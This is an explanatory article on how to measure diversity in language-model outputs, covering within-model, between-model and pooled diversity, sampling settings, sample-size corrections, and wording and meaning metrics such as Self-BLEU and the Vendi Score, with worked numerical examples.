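# Measuring how much language models differ in behaviour, within one model and between models

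## What it means for language models to differ

A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Studies of how much these assistants differ have reached opposite conclusions. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which assistant wrote a text, using the 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It was right for 97.1% of texts, where guessing would get 20%. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared 253 pairs of models. In 245 of them, the two models' answers to a prompt resembled each other more than two people's answers did.

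Both results can be right because they measure different things. The difference is easier to understand once we know how an assistant is made and why it doesn't always give the same answer.

### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model. If a base model is given a question, it may answer it or continue with more questions, since its training text contains both patterns.

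Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request, in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the earlier model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a scoring program or a second model gives each a reward, and training makes the answers with high rewards more probable. Companies combine and order these stages differently, and some skip one.

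The training stages affect diversity because the reward for a good answer includes nothing for variety unless the developers add it. If "oak" earns a slightly higher reward than "elm", training can make "oak" more likely until "elm" almost disappears, although many recipes also penalise drift from the earlier model. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) therefore tracks the similarity of answers stage by stage in two openly documented families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. A base model and its assistant can also be easy to tell apart. Sun and colleagues distinguished the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B from single texts with 96.8% accuracy, so any claim about how varied a model is should state the training stage.

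An assistant can answer the same question differently on two occasions, even after its training is finished. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each draw changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) represents the possible answers as a tree, in which each branch adds a token and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. On this view a model is a probability distribution over answers, and each answer it gives is a draw from that distribution.

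Temperature is the setting that controls how often the software draws less likely words. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose "oak" has probability 0.8 and "elm" 0.2 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 "oak" rises to 0.94, at T = 2 it falls to 0.67, and as T approaches 0 its probability approaches 1. Because temperature changes the spread across many draws, it is hard to infer from a single answer. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five temperatures had produced a given text from one model, and it was right 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

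### Four things that can vary

Rios-Sialer argues that diversity is meaningful only relative to a stated context, because people disagree about which differences matter. Researchers have mostly measured differences in wording, content, stance on contested issues, and mistakes.

Studies most often conflate differences in wording with differences in content. If two assistants both advise freezing stale bread, one in a numbered list and the other in a chatty paragraph, their answers differ in wording but not in content. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) builds on this distinction, treating vocabulary and sentence structure as form, and meaning as content.

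Readers consider both meaning and form when they judge how similar two responses are. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight annotators to rate 90 pairs of responses for overall similarity, and later for similarity of meaning and of form separately. Similarity of meaning strongly predicted the overall rating with form held constant (a partial correlation of 0.71), and similarity of form predicted it less strongly with meaning held constant (0.33). They concluded that, across 18 models, assistants "say similar things in different words".

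A classifier can tell language models apart by any consistent difference between their responses, including habits of phrasing. When Sun and colleagues shuffled the words of each response at random, accuracy hardly fell. Much of the signal therefore lies in which words a model favours. The classifier also picks up differences beyond phrasing, because accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the responses.

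Stance is the position an answer takes where informed people disagree. Two assistants asked whether cities should ban cars from their centres may list the same considerations but reach opposite conclusions, and a score for content could rate their answers as close. Some differences in judgement seem to belong to the model and persist across languages. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) compares models' judgements about stories in several languages. A model's pattern of departures from the other models in one language correlated with its pattern in another at 0.56 on average, though this consistency varied a good deal between models and between language pairs.

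Mistakes arise only where there is a right answer. Two models might write very differently and still fail on the same arithmetic problem, even with the same wrong answer. Similarity of meaning between models' outputs is a poor guide to whether they fail together. Tieman (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, scored pairs of models from a set of 38 by how much better their raw outputs compress together than apart. This score helped predict which pairs fail together, even after controlling for semantic similarity and capability.

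### The measuring terms

To compare the meaning of two texts automatically, researchers usually turn each into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more. A separate network computes these numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For example, "The cat slept" and "The kitten dozed" should get nearly the same list.

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two embeddings match. Each embedding is a list of numbers. The calculation multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular directions. For example, (1, 0) and (3, 0) score 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0. The score can fail to reflect what a reader notices immediately. One pair of responses in the data of Qiu and colleagues had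 a cosine similarity of 0.852, and annotators rated it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

If a researcher can sort a model's answers into types, entropy measures how uncertain the type of the next answer is. The formula is H = −Σ p ln p, where p is each type's share of the answers and the sum runs over all types. A model that always answers "oak" has entropy 0, while one that answers "oak" half the time and "elm" the other half has entropy ln 2, about 0.69.

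Entropy is hard to interpret, so ecologists convert it to an effective number, which is the number of equally common types that would give the same entropy. Jost's *Entropy and diversity* compares a community of eight equally common species with one of sixteen. Most people would call the second twice as diverse, but the entropies, using logarithms to base two, are 3 and 4. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives effective numbers of 8 and 16. A 90–10 split between "oak" and "elm" has an effective number of 1.38.

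The effective number can be much smaller than the actual number. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write metaphors about time. The 617 responses that used a single metaphor compared time to eleven different things, but 85.1% of them compared it to a river, so the effective number was only 1.86.

A similarity score means little without a null model, which is an assumption about how similar answers would be if the language models had nothing special in common ("model" here has its statistical sense). Two language models that answer "heads" or "tails" at random agree half the time, so 50% agreement is not evidence of a link between them. The null is harder to choose for free text, and the choice can change the conclusion. The 2025 study that reported an "Artificial Hivemind" used answers to unrelated prompts as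 its null, and Schaeffer and colleagues put the median cosine similarity of such pairs at about 0.11. They then measured pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and got medians of 0.70 to 0.72. A cosine similarity of 0.8 is therefore far above the first null but only slightly above the second.

A human baseline is the variety found when people answer the same prompts. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, the average cosine similarity between two people's answers was 0.657, and 245 of the 253 model pairs gave answers more similar than that. Because a person can't be reset and asked again, the figure comes from about three different annotators per prompt. Its natural counterpart is therefore the similarity between different models, and comparing it with repeated answers from one model would confuse differences between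 individuals with variation within one. The eight model pairs below the human average don't show real variety, because each includes one of two very small models whose answers outside English break down into incoherent strings.

### Within one model, between models, and pooled

Researchers use the phrase "the diversity of language models" for three quantities. Within-model diversity is how much one model's answers to the same prompt vary across repeated samples. Between-model diversity is how much answer distributions differ from model to model. Pooled diversity is the variety in all the models' answers combined. Ecologists make the same distinction for plots of land in a region, and call the three quantities alpha, beta and gamma diversity, respectively.

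The pooled figure can't replace the others, as a small example shows. Two models each answer the prompt "Name a tree" many times. In case A, one model always answers "oak" and the other always answers "elm". In case B, both models answer "oak" half the time and "elm" half the time. In both cases, the pooled answers are half "oak" and half "elm", with entropy ln 2 and an effective number of 2.

The two cases differ once the answers are grouped by model. In case A each model has entropy 0, so the average is 0 and the within-model effective number is exp(0) = 1. In case B each model has entropy ln 2, so the within-model effective number is 2. Dividing the pooled number by the within-model number gives a between-model number of 2 in case A and 1 in case B. *Defining, measuring, and partitioning species diversity* (Tuomisto, 2017) interprets this ratio as the effective number of distinct units,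 so case A contains two distinct models and case B contains, in effect, only one.

Two further cases fill in the remaining combinations.

| Case | First model | Second model | Pooled | Within-model | Pooled ÷ within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always oak | always elm | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | oak or elm, half each | oak or elm, half each | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | always oak | always oak | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | oak or elm, half each | ash or pine, half each | 4 | 2 | 2 |

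Case C is a small example of a hivemind. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, the hivemind thesis requires both quantities to be low, meaning that each model repeats itself and all the models repeat the same thing. Real models mostly fall between the extreme cases. For example, if the first model answers "oak" 90% of the time and "elm" 10%, and the second does the reverse, the pooled number is still 2, the within-model number is 1.38 and the ratio is 1.45.

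With equally weighted models, the ratio runs from 1, when all distributions are identical, to the number of models, when no two share an answer. The calculation averages the entropies before taking the exponential, and this order matters. Jost shows that dividing raw entropies, without taking the exponential, can make very different communities look similar. In one example, a bird community in Costa Rica and another in Indonesia each have 50 equally common species, with none in common. The average entropy within a community is 85% of the pooled entropy, which suggests that the two are very similar. With effective numbers, the same share is 50%, the lowest value two equally weighted communities can have. Two language models that each give 50 equally likely answers, with no overlap, would produce the same percentages.

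The split also works without sorting answers into types. Schaeffer and colleagues apply it to embeddings, measuring spread as the average of 1 minus the cosine over all pairs of answers. Here the parts add instead of multiplying. If each model contributes the same number of answers, pooled spread equals within-model spread plus between-model spread, where between-model spread is the variance of the models' average embeddings. For their 15 models and 12 metaphor topics, the pooled spread was about 0.34. A little over half of that (0.19) was within models, and roughly 0.15 was between them.

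All of this requires sampling each model repeatedly on the same prompt. With only one answer per model, an "oak" and an "elm" could have come from case A or case B, and no formula can distinguish the two cases. Taking one answer to each of many different prompts doesn't help either, because much of the variety then comes from the prompts.

### Who needs which quantity

A user who asks one assistant for twenty story ideas depends on within-model diversity. In case A, that user gets "oak" twenty times, and another model that answers "elm" helps only if the user switches to it.

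An organisation that combines several models, say by letting them vote or by having one check another's work, needs between-model diversity, above all in the mistakes the models make. Differences in tone do not help. If the models tend to fail on the same items (error correlation), adding a second model helps little.

For a society that relies on a few suppliers, the relevant quantity is pooled diversity, compared with the variety people would produce without the assistants. Rios-Sialer fears that models reproduce the dominant patterns in their training data and lose the rare ones, which hurts minorities first and eventually narrows what everyone can draw on. The pool should weight each model by how much people use it. If nine tenths of the public in case A consult the "oak" model, the effective number of answers in circulation is 1.38, even though two quite different models are on the market.

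## Choosing the prompts, the models and the number of samples

Much of a diversity result depends on choices researchers make before they compute any score. Two groups can apply the same formula to the same model and get different results because one asked for stories and the other for facts, or because one collected fifty answers per prompt and the other eight.

### Which differences count

Someone who asks five times for the largest Spanish-speaking country wants the same answer each time, but five identical answers to a request for a riddle are a defect. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight types and state for each what would make two answers meaningfully different. For a question with one correct answer, nothing would make them meaningfully different. Answers to a maths problem may use different methods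 but should reach the same result, and pieces of creative writing differ in elements such as plot, genre or setting. The remaining types are questions with many correct answers, random choices such as a dice roll, design problems, encyclopedia-style questions, and requests for advice or opinions.

To test the scheme, eleven annotators who had not seen it labelled 105 pairs of answers as the same or meaningfully different. Language models that applied the scheme to the same pairs agreed closely with the majority of the annotators (rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.94). The correlation for a standard embedding score was 0.78 overall, but only 0.43 on questions with one right answer. The test was small, and it left out maths problems because the annotators lacked the training to judge them.

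Increasing variety on every kind of prompt can make a model's answers worse while raising its overall diversity score. When Jain and colleagues raised the temperature or asked for different answers, models gave an average of two different answers to questions that have only one answer.

Even when a question has a fixed answer, there can be different ways to reach it. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked repeatedly to prove that there are infinitely many primes gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know many others. A score that checks only whether each proof is valid would not detect this lack of variety.

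Some of the variety in a model's answers comes from mistakes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) took 16 answers per prompt from a base model and its post-trained descendants, and measured the spread over all answers and over the correct ones only. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the spread lost in post-training was still missing among the correct answers, so the range of correct answers had narrowed too. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the figure was below 10%, and nearly all the loss came from the models writing fewer wrong programs.

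For open-ended requests, Rios-Sialer wants the people affected to name the differences they care about, and measures those. In a demonstration, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse. When the opening didn't specify the nurse's gender, the stories defaulted to a woman in a relationship with a man. A researcher who scored only plot and setting might have called the same stories varied.

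The wording of a prompt also affects how much the answers vary. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 everyday categories, eight times each. They answered "Name a gemstone" with "diamond" 30% of the time. When 44 of the models were asked to name "a precious stone" instead, they answered "diamond" 88% of the time. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 200 prompt templates for each of 155 topics, so that its results depend less on any one phrasing.

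### Temperature and top-p

Most studies set top-p as well as temperature. Top-p limits the draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p. The two settings interact. In the earlier example, "oak" has probability 0.8 and "elm" 0.2. At temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, both can appear, and the effective number of answers is 1.65. With the same top-p, lowering the temperature to 0.6 raises the probability of "oak" to 0.91. Because this exceeds 0.9 on its own, "elm" never appears and the effective number is 1.

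Published studies differ by about this much in their sampling settings. Wright and colleagues used temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, while Karouzos and colleagues used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues applied 0.6 to every model, although the recommended temperature for their base model is 1.0. Using the same settings controls the comparison, but it also makes the base model look less varied than it would be in ordinary use. Raising the temperature doesn't fix a model whose outputs vary little, since earlier work that Rios-Sialer cites found that it adds more incoherence than novelty.

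A requested setting may also have no effect. Parikh repeated the census at temperature 0, where a model should give nearly the same answer every time. Variety fell for 58 of the 105 models and stayed the same for the other 47, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. The figure of 47 may somewhat overstate how many models the setting had no effect on, because a model that already repeats itself at temperature 1 has almost no variety to lose.

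Where the temperature setting did take effect, changing it changed how the models ranked. WizardLM-2, a community-tuned model, gave the fifth most unusual answers of all 105 models at temperature 1 and the most conventional at temperature 0. A study that requests the same temperature for every model should therefore also report how often each model repeats itself.

### Templates, system prompts, reasoning and length

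Chat software wraps each user message in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five post-trained models nine tasks, once with the full template and once with the bare instruction. The bare instruction produced more varied answers in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. For one set of short stories, the average cosine distance between completions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct doubled, from 0.19 with the template to 0.38 without it. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", restored only part of the variety lost with the full template.

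A researcher who gives a base model plain text and its assistant the template changes the training and the format at once, so either could explain a difference in behaviour. Adding a third condition, the assistant with plain text, separates the two effects. Users still have reason to keep the template, because Yun and colleagues found that maths and instruction-following scores depend on using the same format in training and in use.

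A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. Parikh used none. Chat products usually have one, so the census describes the models but not necessarily the products built on them. Researchers should publish the system prompt with their results, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting alone reliably raises measured diversity.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Karouzos and colleagues delete the reasoning and score only the final answer. If the reasoning were kept, the score would also reflect how much it varies between responses, even when the final answers agree.

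It is less clear whether reasoning itself narrows the answers. In Parikh's census, 22 of the 25 models that let users switch reasoning off gave more conventional answers with it on. Karouzos and colleagues suppressed reasoning in OLMo 3 models and found the final answers about as uniform as before, apart from a slight rise for stories and one other task. These findings are compatible because Parikh measured how closely a model's answers match those of other models, while Karouzos and colleagues measured how much a model repeats itself.

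Differences in length can look like differences in content. In a pilot, Parikh scored free-form answers with embeddings, and Ernie 4.5 was the clearest outlier. Inspection showed that this was due to its wordiness and formatting, and with a one-word limit it ranked in the more conventional half of the models. The limit also affects the results. Without it, "oak" was just as dominant among trees (95%, against 94% with it), but the ranking of the models shifted considerably (a rank correlation of 0.58), and the favourite painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh.

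### Which models to include

Companies release many versions of their models, and these often share training data and methods, so they are not independent observations. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), for instance, includes several Mistral releases. If half the models in a study come from one company, a high average similarity may only reflect how similar that company's models are to each other.

Parikh found such a resemblance even in one-word answers. For 56 of the 93 models with relatives in the census, the model with the most similar unusual answers was a relative, whereas the null model predicted 43. Removing each model's relatives from the comparison hardly changed the ranking of models by how unusual they were (a rank correlation of 0.993). GPT-5.6 Sol moved most visibly, from 25th to 17th most unusual, because 16 of the models were GPTs. Relatives could distort the ranking more in a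 smaller set of models from fewer companies.

Including many obscure models, such as weak or persona-tuned ones, has the opposite effect and can make the market look more varied than it is for most users. Among the 87 models from major labs, the most common answer made up 64% of answers in the average category, compared with 56% among the other 18 models, which were small, persona-tuned or built for search. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 49% of the answers from the major labs' models were "serendipity", compared with 28% from the rest. The choice of models also changes estimates of error correlation.

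I would trust a claim about "language models" more if it held both with and without the small models.

### What to resample

Researchers usually get a margin of error by bootstrapping. They randomly draw items from the original dataset, with replacement, to make a new one of the same size, so some items repeat and others are left out. They then recompute the score, repeat both steps a few thousand times, and take the spread of the scores as the margin, which depends on what they treat as an item.

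Suppose a model gives 8 answers to each of 96 prompts, 768 in all. Resampling individual answers treats them as 768 independent pieces of evidence. But if the 8 answers to each prompt are identical, there are only 96 independent pieces, and the correct margin of error is √8, or about 2.8, times as wide. Parikh therefore resamples whole categories, and Wright and colleagues resample whole topics.

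Resampling prompts shows whether a result would hold for other prompts of the same kind. To learn whether it would hold for other models, a researcher has to resample models, or whole families when some of the models are related. Resampling pairs of models is a poor substitute because each model appears in many pairs. The 253 pairs in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* come from only 23 models, so one unusual model affects 22 pairs. When a bootstrap draws the same model twice, its pairing with itself must also be dropped, because it would otherwise count as near-perfect similarity.

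As an alternative, Parikh randomly picked one model from each family to form the comparison group, and repeated this 200 times. The three most unusual models and the most conventional one each had the same rank in every draw.

### How many samples

Small samples make a model's answers look less varied than they are. If a model has ten equally likely answers and a researcher samples it eight times, the chance that a particular answer never appears is 0.9 to the power 8, or 0.43. The expected number of distinct answers is therefore 10 × (1 − 0.43), about 5.7. The entropy of the sample averages 1.65 nats instead of the true 2.30, which corresponds to an effective number of 5.2 answers instead of 10.

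Parikh took 8 samples per prompt, Karouzos and colleagues took 16, and *Artificial Hivemind* took 50. The same calculation shows how these sample sizes would affect measurements of two imaginary models, one with 10 equally likely answers and one with 100.

| Samples | Distinct answers (10 possible) | Distinct answers (100 possible) | Distinct answers ÷ samples (10 possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 0.71 |
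| 16 | 8.1 | 14.9 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 39.5 | 0.20 |

The raw counts suggest that the ten-answer model became more varied between the studies. Dividing them by the number of samples, a common adjustment, makes it seem to have become much less varied. Equal sample sizes don't fully solve the problem either. With eight samples each, the second model looks only a third more varied than the first, although it has ten times as many answers.

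Small samples also make models look more different from each other than they are. If two copies of the ten-answer model each give eight answers, the pooled effective number is about 7.2 and the within-model number about 5.2. Their ratio is about 1.4, although the true between-model number is 1. Researchers can measure this noise by comparing one model with itself. Parikh did something similar for the whole group when checking for change over three months. The distance between the July and autumn answers was 0.031 bits per category, hardly more than the 0.028 between two random halves of the same runs.

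A researcher can avoid the bias by scoring pairs of answers instead. For the ten-answer model, 10% of pairs match on average, whether the researcher draws eight samples or fifty. The average cosine similarity over pairs has the same advantage, but neither score gives the number of different answers.

Other corrections estimate what the sample missed. Answers that appear only once are a sign that more remain unseen. The Good–Turing method estimates the sample's coverage, the probability that the next answer will be one already seen, as 1 − f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of answers seen once and n is the number of samples. Suppose eight samples contain "oak" three times, "elm" twice, and "ash", "pine" and "fir" once each. The estimated coverage is 1 − 3/8 = 0.625, and dividing the five different answers seen by 0.625 gives an estimate of eight in all.

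The Chao–Shen estimator carries this over to entropy. It multiplies each answer's share p by the coverage C, and divides each term of the entropy by the probability that the answer would turn up in the sample at all:

H = −Σ Cp ln(Cp) / (1 − (1 − Cp)ⁿ)

In the example, the effective number rises from 4.5 to 7.6.

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) tested such corrections on five small models. Nobody knows a language model's true entropy over meanings, so they used an estimate from 100 samples as the reference and checked how close estimates from ten samples came to it. On biomedical questions, the uncorrected entropy had a mean squared error of 1.64 to 2.04, depending on the model. Chao–Shen reduced this to between 0.96 and 1.31. Good–Turing fails when every answer in the sample is different, because it then estimates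 coverage as zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combined it with an estimate based on how strongly the answers imply one another, which reduced the error to between 0.69 and 0.83. *SENECA* (2026) also tests estimators on samples of 10 to 50 organisms from ecological populations whose full make-up is known, so those tests don't rely on an estimated reference.

Wright and colleagues adjust the samples being compared rather than the diversity score. They estimate the coverage of each model's sample with a refinement of Good–Turing that also uses the number of answers seen exactly twice. Then they discard part of the better-covered samples at random until all have the same coverage as the worst. This is fairer than giving every model the same number of samples, because a sample large enough to capture nearly all of a narrow model's answers may capture only a fraction of a varied model's. They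 did not cut the models down to the coverage of web search, which was often lower than any model's, because that would have discarded too much. The diversity they report for search is therefore only a lower bound.

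## Scoring variety of wording and variety of meaning

Some formulas score the variety among several answers to one prompt by comparing their words, and others compare their embeddings as a proxy for meaning. The choice matters because answers can share most of their words but express different ideas, as "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" do, or express the same idea with no words in common, as "Time is a river" and "The hours flow like water" do.

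### Wording scores

The simplest wording score is distinct-n. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and distinct-n is the share of n-grams in a set of answers that are different from one another:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

Distinct-1, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, can give a higher score to two sentences that repeat one idea than to two that express different ideas. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" express different ideas, but only five of their eight words are different, so they score 5/8, or 0.63. "Time is a river" and "The hours flow like water" repeat one idea, but all nine words are different, so they score 9/9, or 1.0. Distinct-2, which counts pairs of adjacent words instead of single words, has the same problem, scoring the first two sentences 4/6 and the second two 7/7.

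Distinct-n also falls as texts get longer, because any writer soon has to reuse words such as "the". The expectation-adjusted version, EAD, corrects for this. It divides the number of different words by the number to expect if someone drew equally many words at random from a fixed vocabulary:

EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᶜ])

Here N is the number of different words, C the total number of words and V the size of the vocabulary. If a program picks words at random from a list of 1,000, a text of 100 words will contain about 95 different ones, and a text of 1,000 words about 632. Distinct-1 drops from 0.95 to 0.63 although the program hasn't changed, while EAD is 1 both times. The correction is only approximate for real text, because some words are far more common than others. EAD also doesn't measure variety of meaning. The metaphors about time are so short that EAD with a realistic vocabulary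 is almost the same as distinct-1.

Self-BLEU measures overlap between answers. It borrows BLEU, a score for machine translation, which checks how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a reference text:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Each p is the share of n-grams of that length that occur in the reference, and BP penalises texts shorter than the reference. Self-BLEU scores each answer using the model's other answers as references, then averages the scores, so a high value means little variety. If we stop at two-word sequences, "Time is a thief" shares three of its four words and two of its three word pairs with "Time is a river", which gives √(3/4 × 2/3) = 0.71. The river and water answers share no words and score 0. With the usual four lengths, both pairs of answers score 0 because neither shares a four-word sequence. Very short answers therefore need a lower maximum sequence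 length or a smoothed formula. Self-BLEU also tends to rise with the number of samples if all the other answers serve as references at once, because each answer is then compared with more possible matches.

The compression ratio measures repetition without requiring a choice of n. The researcher puts all the answers in one file, compresses it with a program such as gzip, and divides the original size by the compressed size. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to an earlier copy, so repetitive answers shrink more. If 10,000 bytes shrink to 2,500, the ratio is 4. Stock phrases and repeated formatting raise the ratio, but so does a larger file, so the files compared should be equally long. Gzip also finds repeats only within about the last 32,000 characters, so in a large file the order of the answers affects the result.

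A string of random words would look very varied on all of these scores, so the scores need a separate check of answer quality alongside them.

Wording and meaning often change together. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann, 2025) scored sets of ten stories for variety of wording, meaning and grammar. The wording score was the average Jaccard distance, which for two texts is 1 minus the number of words they share divided by the number of words that occur in either. This distance is 0.4 between the river and the thief, and 1 between the river and the water. The grammar score used the same measure on pairs of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun. A single underlying factor accounted for 85.8% of the variance in the three scores, and all three contributed to it about equally.

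This doesn't mean a wording score can replace a meaning score. The study sampled its models in five different ways, and a looser sampling setting can change vocabulary, grammar and plot together. Other changes can affect wording and meaning differently. Post-training, for example, can raise variety of wording while lowering variety of meaning.

### Average distance in meaning

The most common meaning score is the mean pairwise cosine distance. For n answers with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, it is

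D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))

where the sum runs over every pair once. As Tevet and Berant (2020) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, averaging over pairs in this way turns any similarity score for two texts into a diversity score for a set.

Rao's quadratic entropy is the same idea for answers that a researcher has already sorted into types. It is the expected distance between two answers drawn at random:

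Q = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of type i, dᵢⱼ is the distance between types i and j, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. Suppose 80% of a model's metaphors compare time to a river and 20% compare it to a thief, and the cosine distance between the two types is 0.3. Then Q is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 0.10. If the types were treated as completely different (a distance of 1), Q would be 0.32. When every answer is its own type, Q equals the mean pairwise distance times (n − 1)/n, because Q also pairs each answer with itself.

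Averages of this kind rise very little when more ideas are added to an already varied set. If a set has k equally common ideas, and the distance between two answers is 0 when they express the same idea and 1 when they don't, the average distance is the probability that two random answers express different ideas, 1 − 1/k. That is 0.5 for two ideas, 0.75 for four and 0.94 for sixteen. Doubling the number of ideas from sixteen to thirty-two adds only 0.03, for a score of 0.97.

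### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, avoid this flattening by turning similarities into an effective number. The calculation has four steps:

1. Make a table K of the similarity between every two answers, with 1 on the diagonal, where each answer meets itself.
2. Divide every entry by the number of answers, n.
3. Compute the eigenvalues λ of the result. These are n numbers that describe how the answers spread over independent directions, and here they are never negative and sum to 1.
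4. Treat the eigenvalues as shares, and take the exponential of their entropy.

VS = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The score is 1 if all answers are identical and n if all similarities between different answers are 0. If the answers contain k equally common and completely different ideas, the score is k, so doubling the number of ideas doubles the score.

For two answers with cosine similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. A cosine of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, with entropy 0.325 and a Vendi Score of about 1.38. A 90–10 split between "oak" and "elm" has the same effective number. A cosine of 0.7 gives eigenvalues of 0.85 and 0.15, and a score of about 1.53.

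The Vendi Score doesn't change when answers are repeated in the same proportions, so it also works for comparing models. Earlier, a model that always answered "oak" and one that always answered "elm" counted as two distinct models, because the calculation treated the answers as having nothing in common. If the two answers have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the pooled Vendi Score is 1.38 and each model's own score is 1. Dividing the pooled score by the individual score gives 1.38 distinct models.

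The Vendi Score also depends on whether different kinds of variation appear in all their combinations. Friedman and Dieng illustrate this with coloured shapes, but it also applies to metaphors. Suppose two answers get 0.5 similarity for sharing an idea and 0.5 for sharing a tone. One set contains a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, each in a formal and a chatty version. Another contains two identical formal river metaphors and two identical chatty thief metaphors. The average similarity between one answer and another is 0.33 in both sets, but the Vendi Score is 2.83 for the first and 2 for the second.

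Some studies report an effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's singular values after they are rescaled to sum to 1. For the similarity table K, this is the Vendi Score. If a researcher uses the matrix of embeddings instead, the singular values are the square roots of K's eigenvalues, and the result is higher. For two answers with a cosine of 0.8, the rescaled singular values are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective rank is 1.75 instead of 1.38. Effective ranks from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies used the same kind of matrix.

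There is also a whole family of Vendi Scores, which Pasarkar and Dieng (2023) introduced in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*. The order q sets how much rare items count:

VS_q = (Σ λ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The ordinary score is the limit as the order q approaches 1. For the two answers with a cosine of 0.8, the score is 1.60 at order 0.5, 1.22 at order 2 and 1.11 at infinite order. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders from 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring diversity, since these are more sensitive to rarer items, and infinite order for detecting duplicates and memorised material.

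Like other effective numbers, the Vendi Score depends on the sample size, so only scores for sets of the same size are comparable. If every pair of answers has a cosine similarity of 0.8, the score is 1.4 for two answers, 3.5 for fifty and 4.7 for two hundred.

### Neighbours, trees and contradictions

Two further scores are sensitive to where the gaps between answers lie. The nearest-neighbour distance takes each answer's distance to the answer most like it, and averages these:

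D_nn = (1/n) × Σ min dᵢⱼ

A low value means that most answers have a near-duplicate in the set. Spanning-tree dispersion links all n answers into one network with the smallest possible total connection length, then averages the lengths of the n − 1 connections.

Suppose four answers form two pairs, with a distance of 0.05 within each pair and 0.6 between the pairs. The nearest-neighbour distance is 0.05. The minimum spanning tree has two short connections and one long one, so its average connection length is 0.23. The mean pairwise distance is 0.42. If the distance between the pairs falls to 0.3, the tree average falls to 0.13 and the mean pairwise distance to 0.22, but the nearest-neighbour distance stays at 0.05. The nearest-neighbour score therefore detects repetition but doesn't measure how different the repeated ideas are.

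*Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) used both scores to check the mean pairwise distance. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote sets of 150 stories, slogans or unusual uses for everyday objects. Asking them to stand out from other possible responses raised the mean pairwise distance by 0.04 for GPT-5.4, 0.05 for Gemini and 0.06 for Claude, and automatic quality scores rose too. The sets were all the same size, which matters because a larger set gives every answer more chances of a close neighbour, and averaging over answers or connections doesn't remove that effect.

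Embeddings can miss a direct disagreement. "Cities should ban cars from their centres" and "Cities should not ban cars from their centres" concern the same topic in nearly the same words, so their embeddings may well be close. An entailment classifier addresses this case. It is a model that reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. One way to score a set is to average over all ordered pairs:

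contradiction score = mean of [P(contradiction) − P(entailment)]

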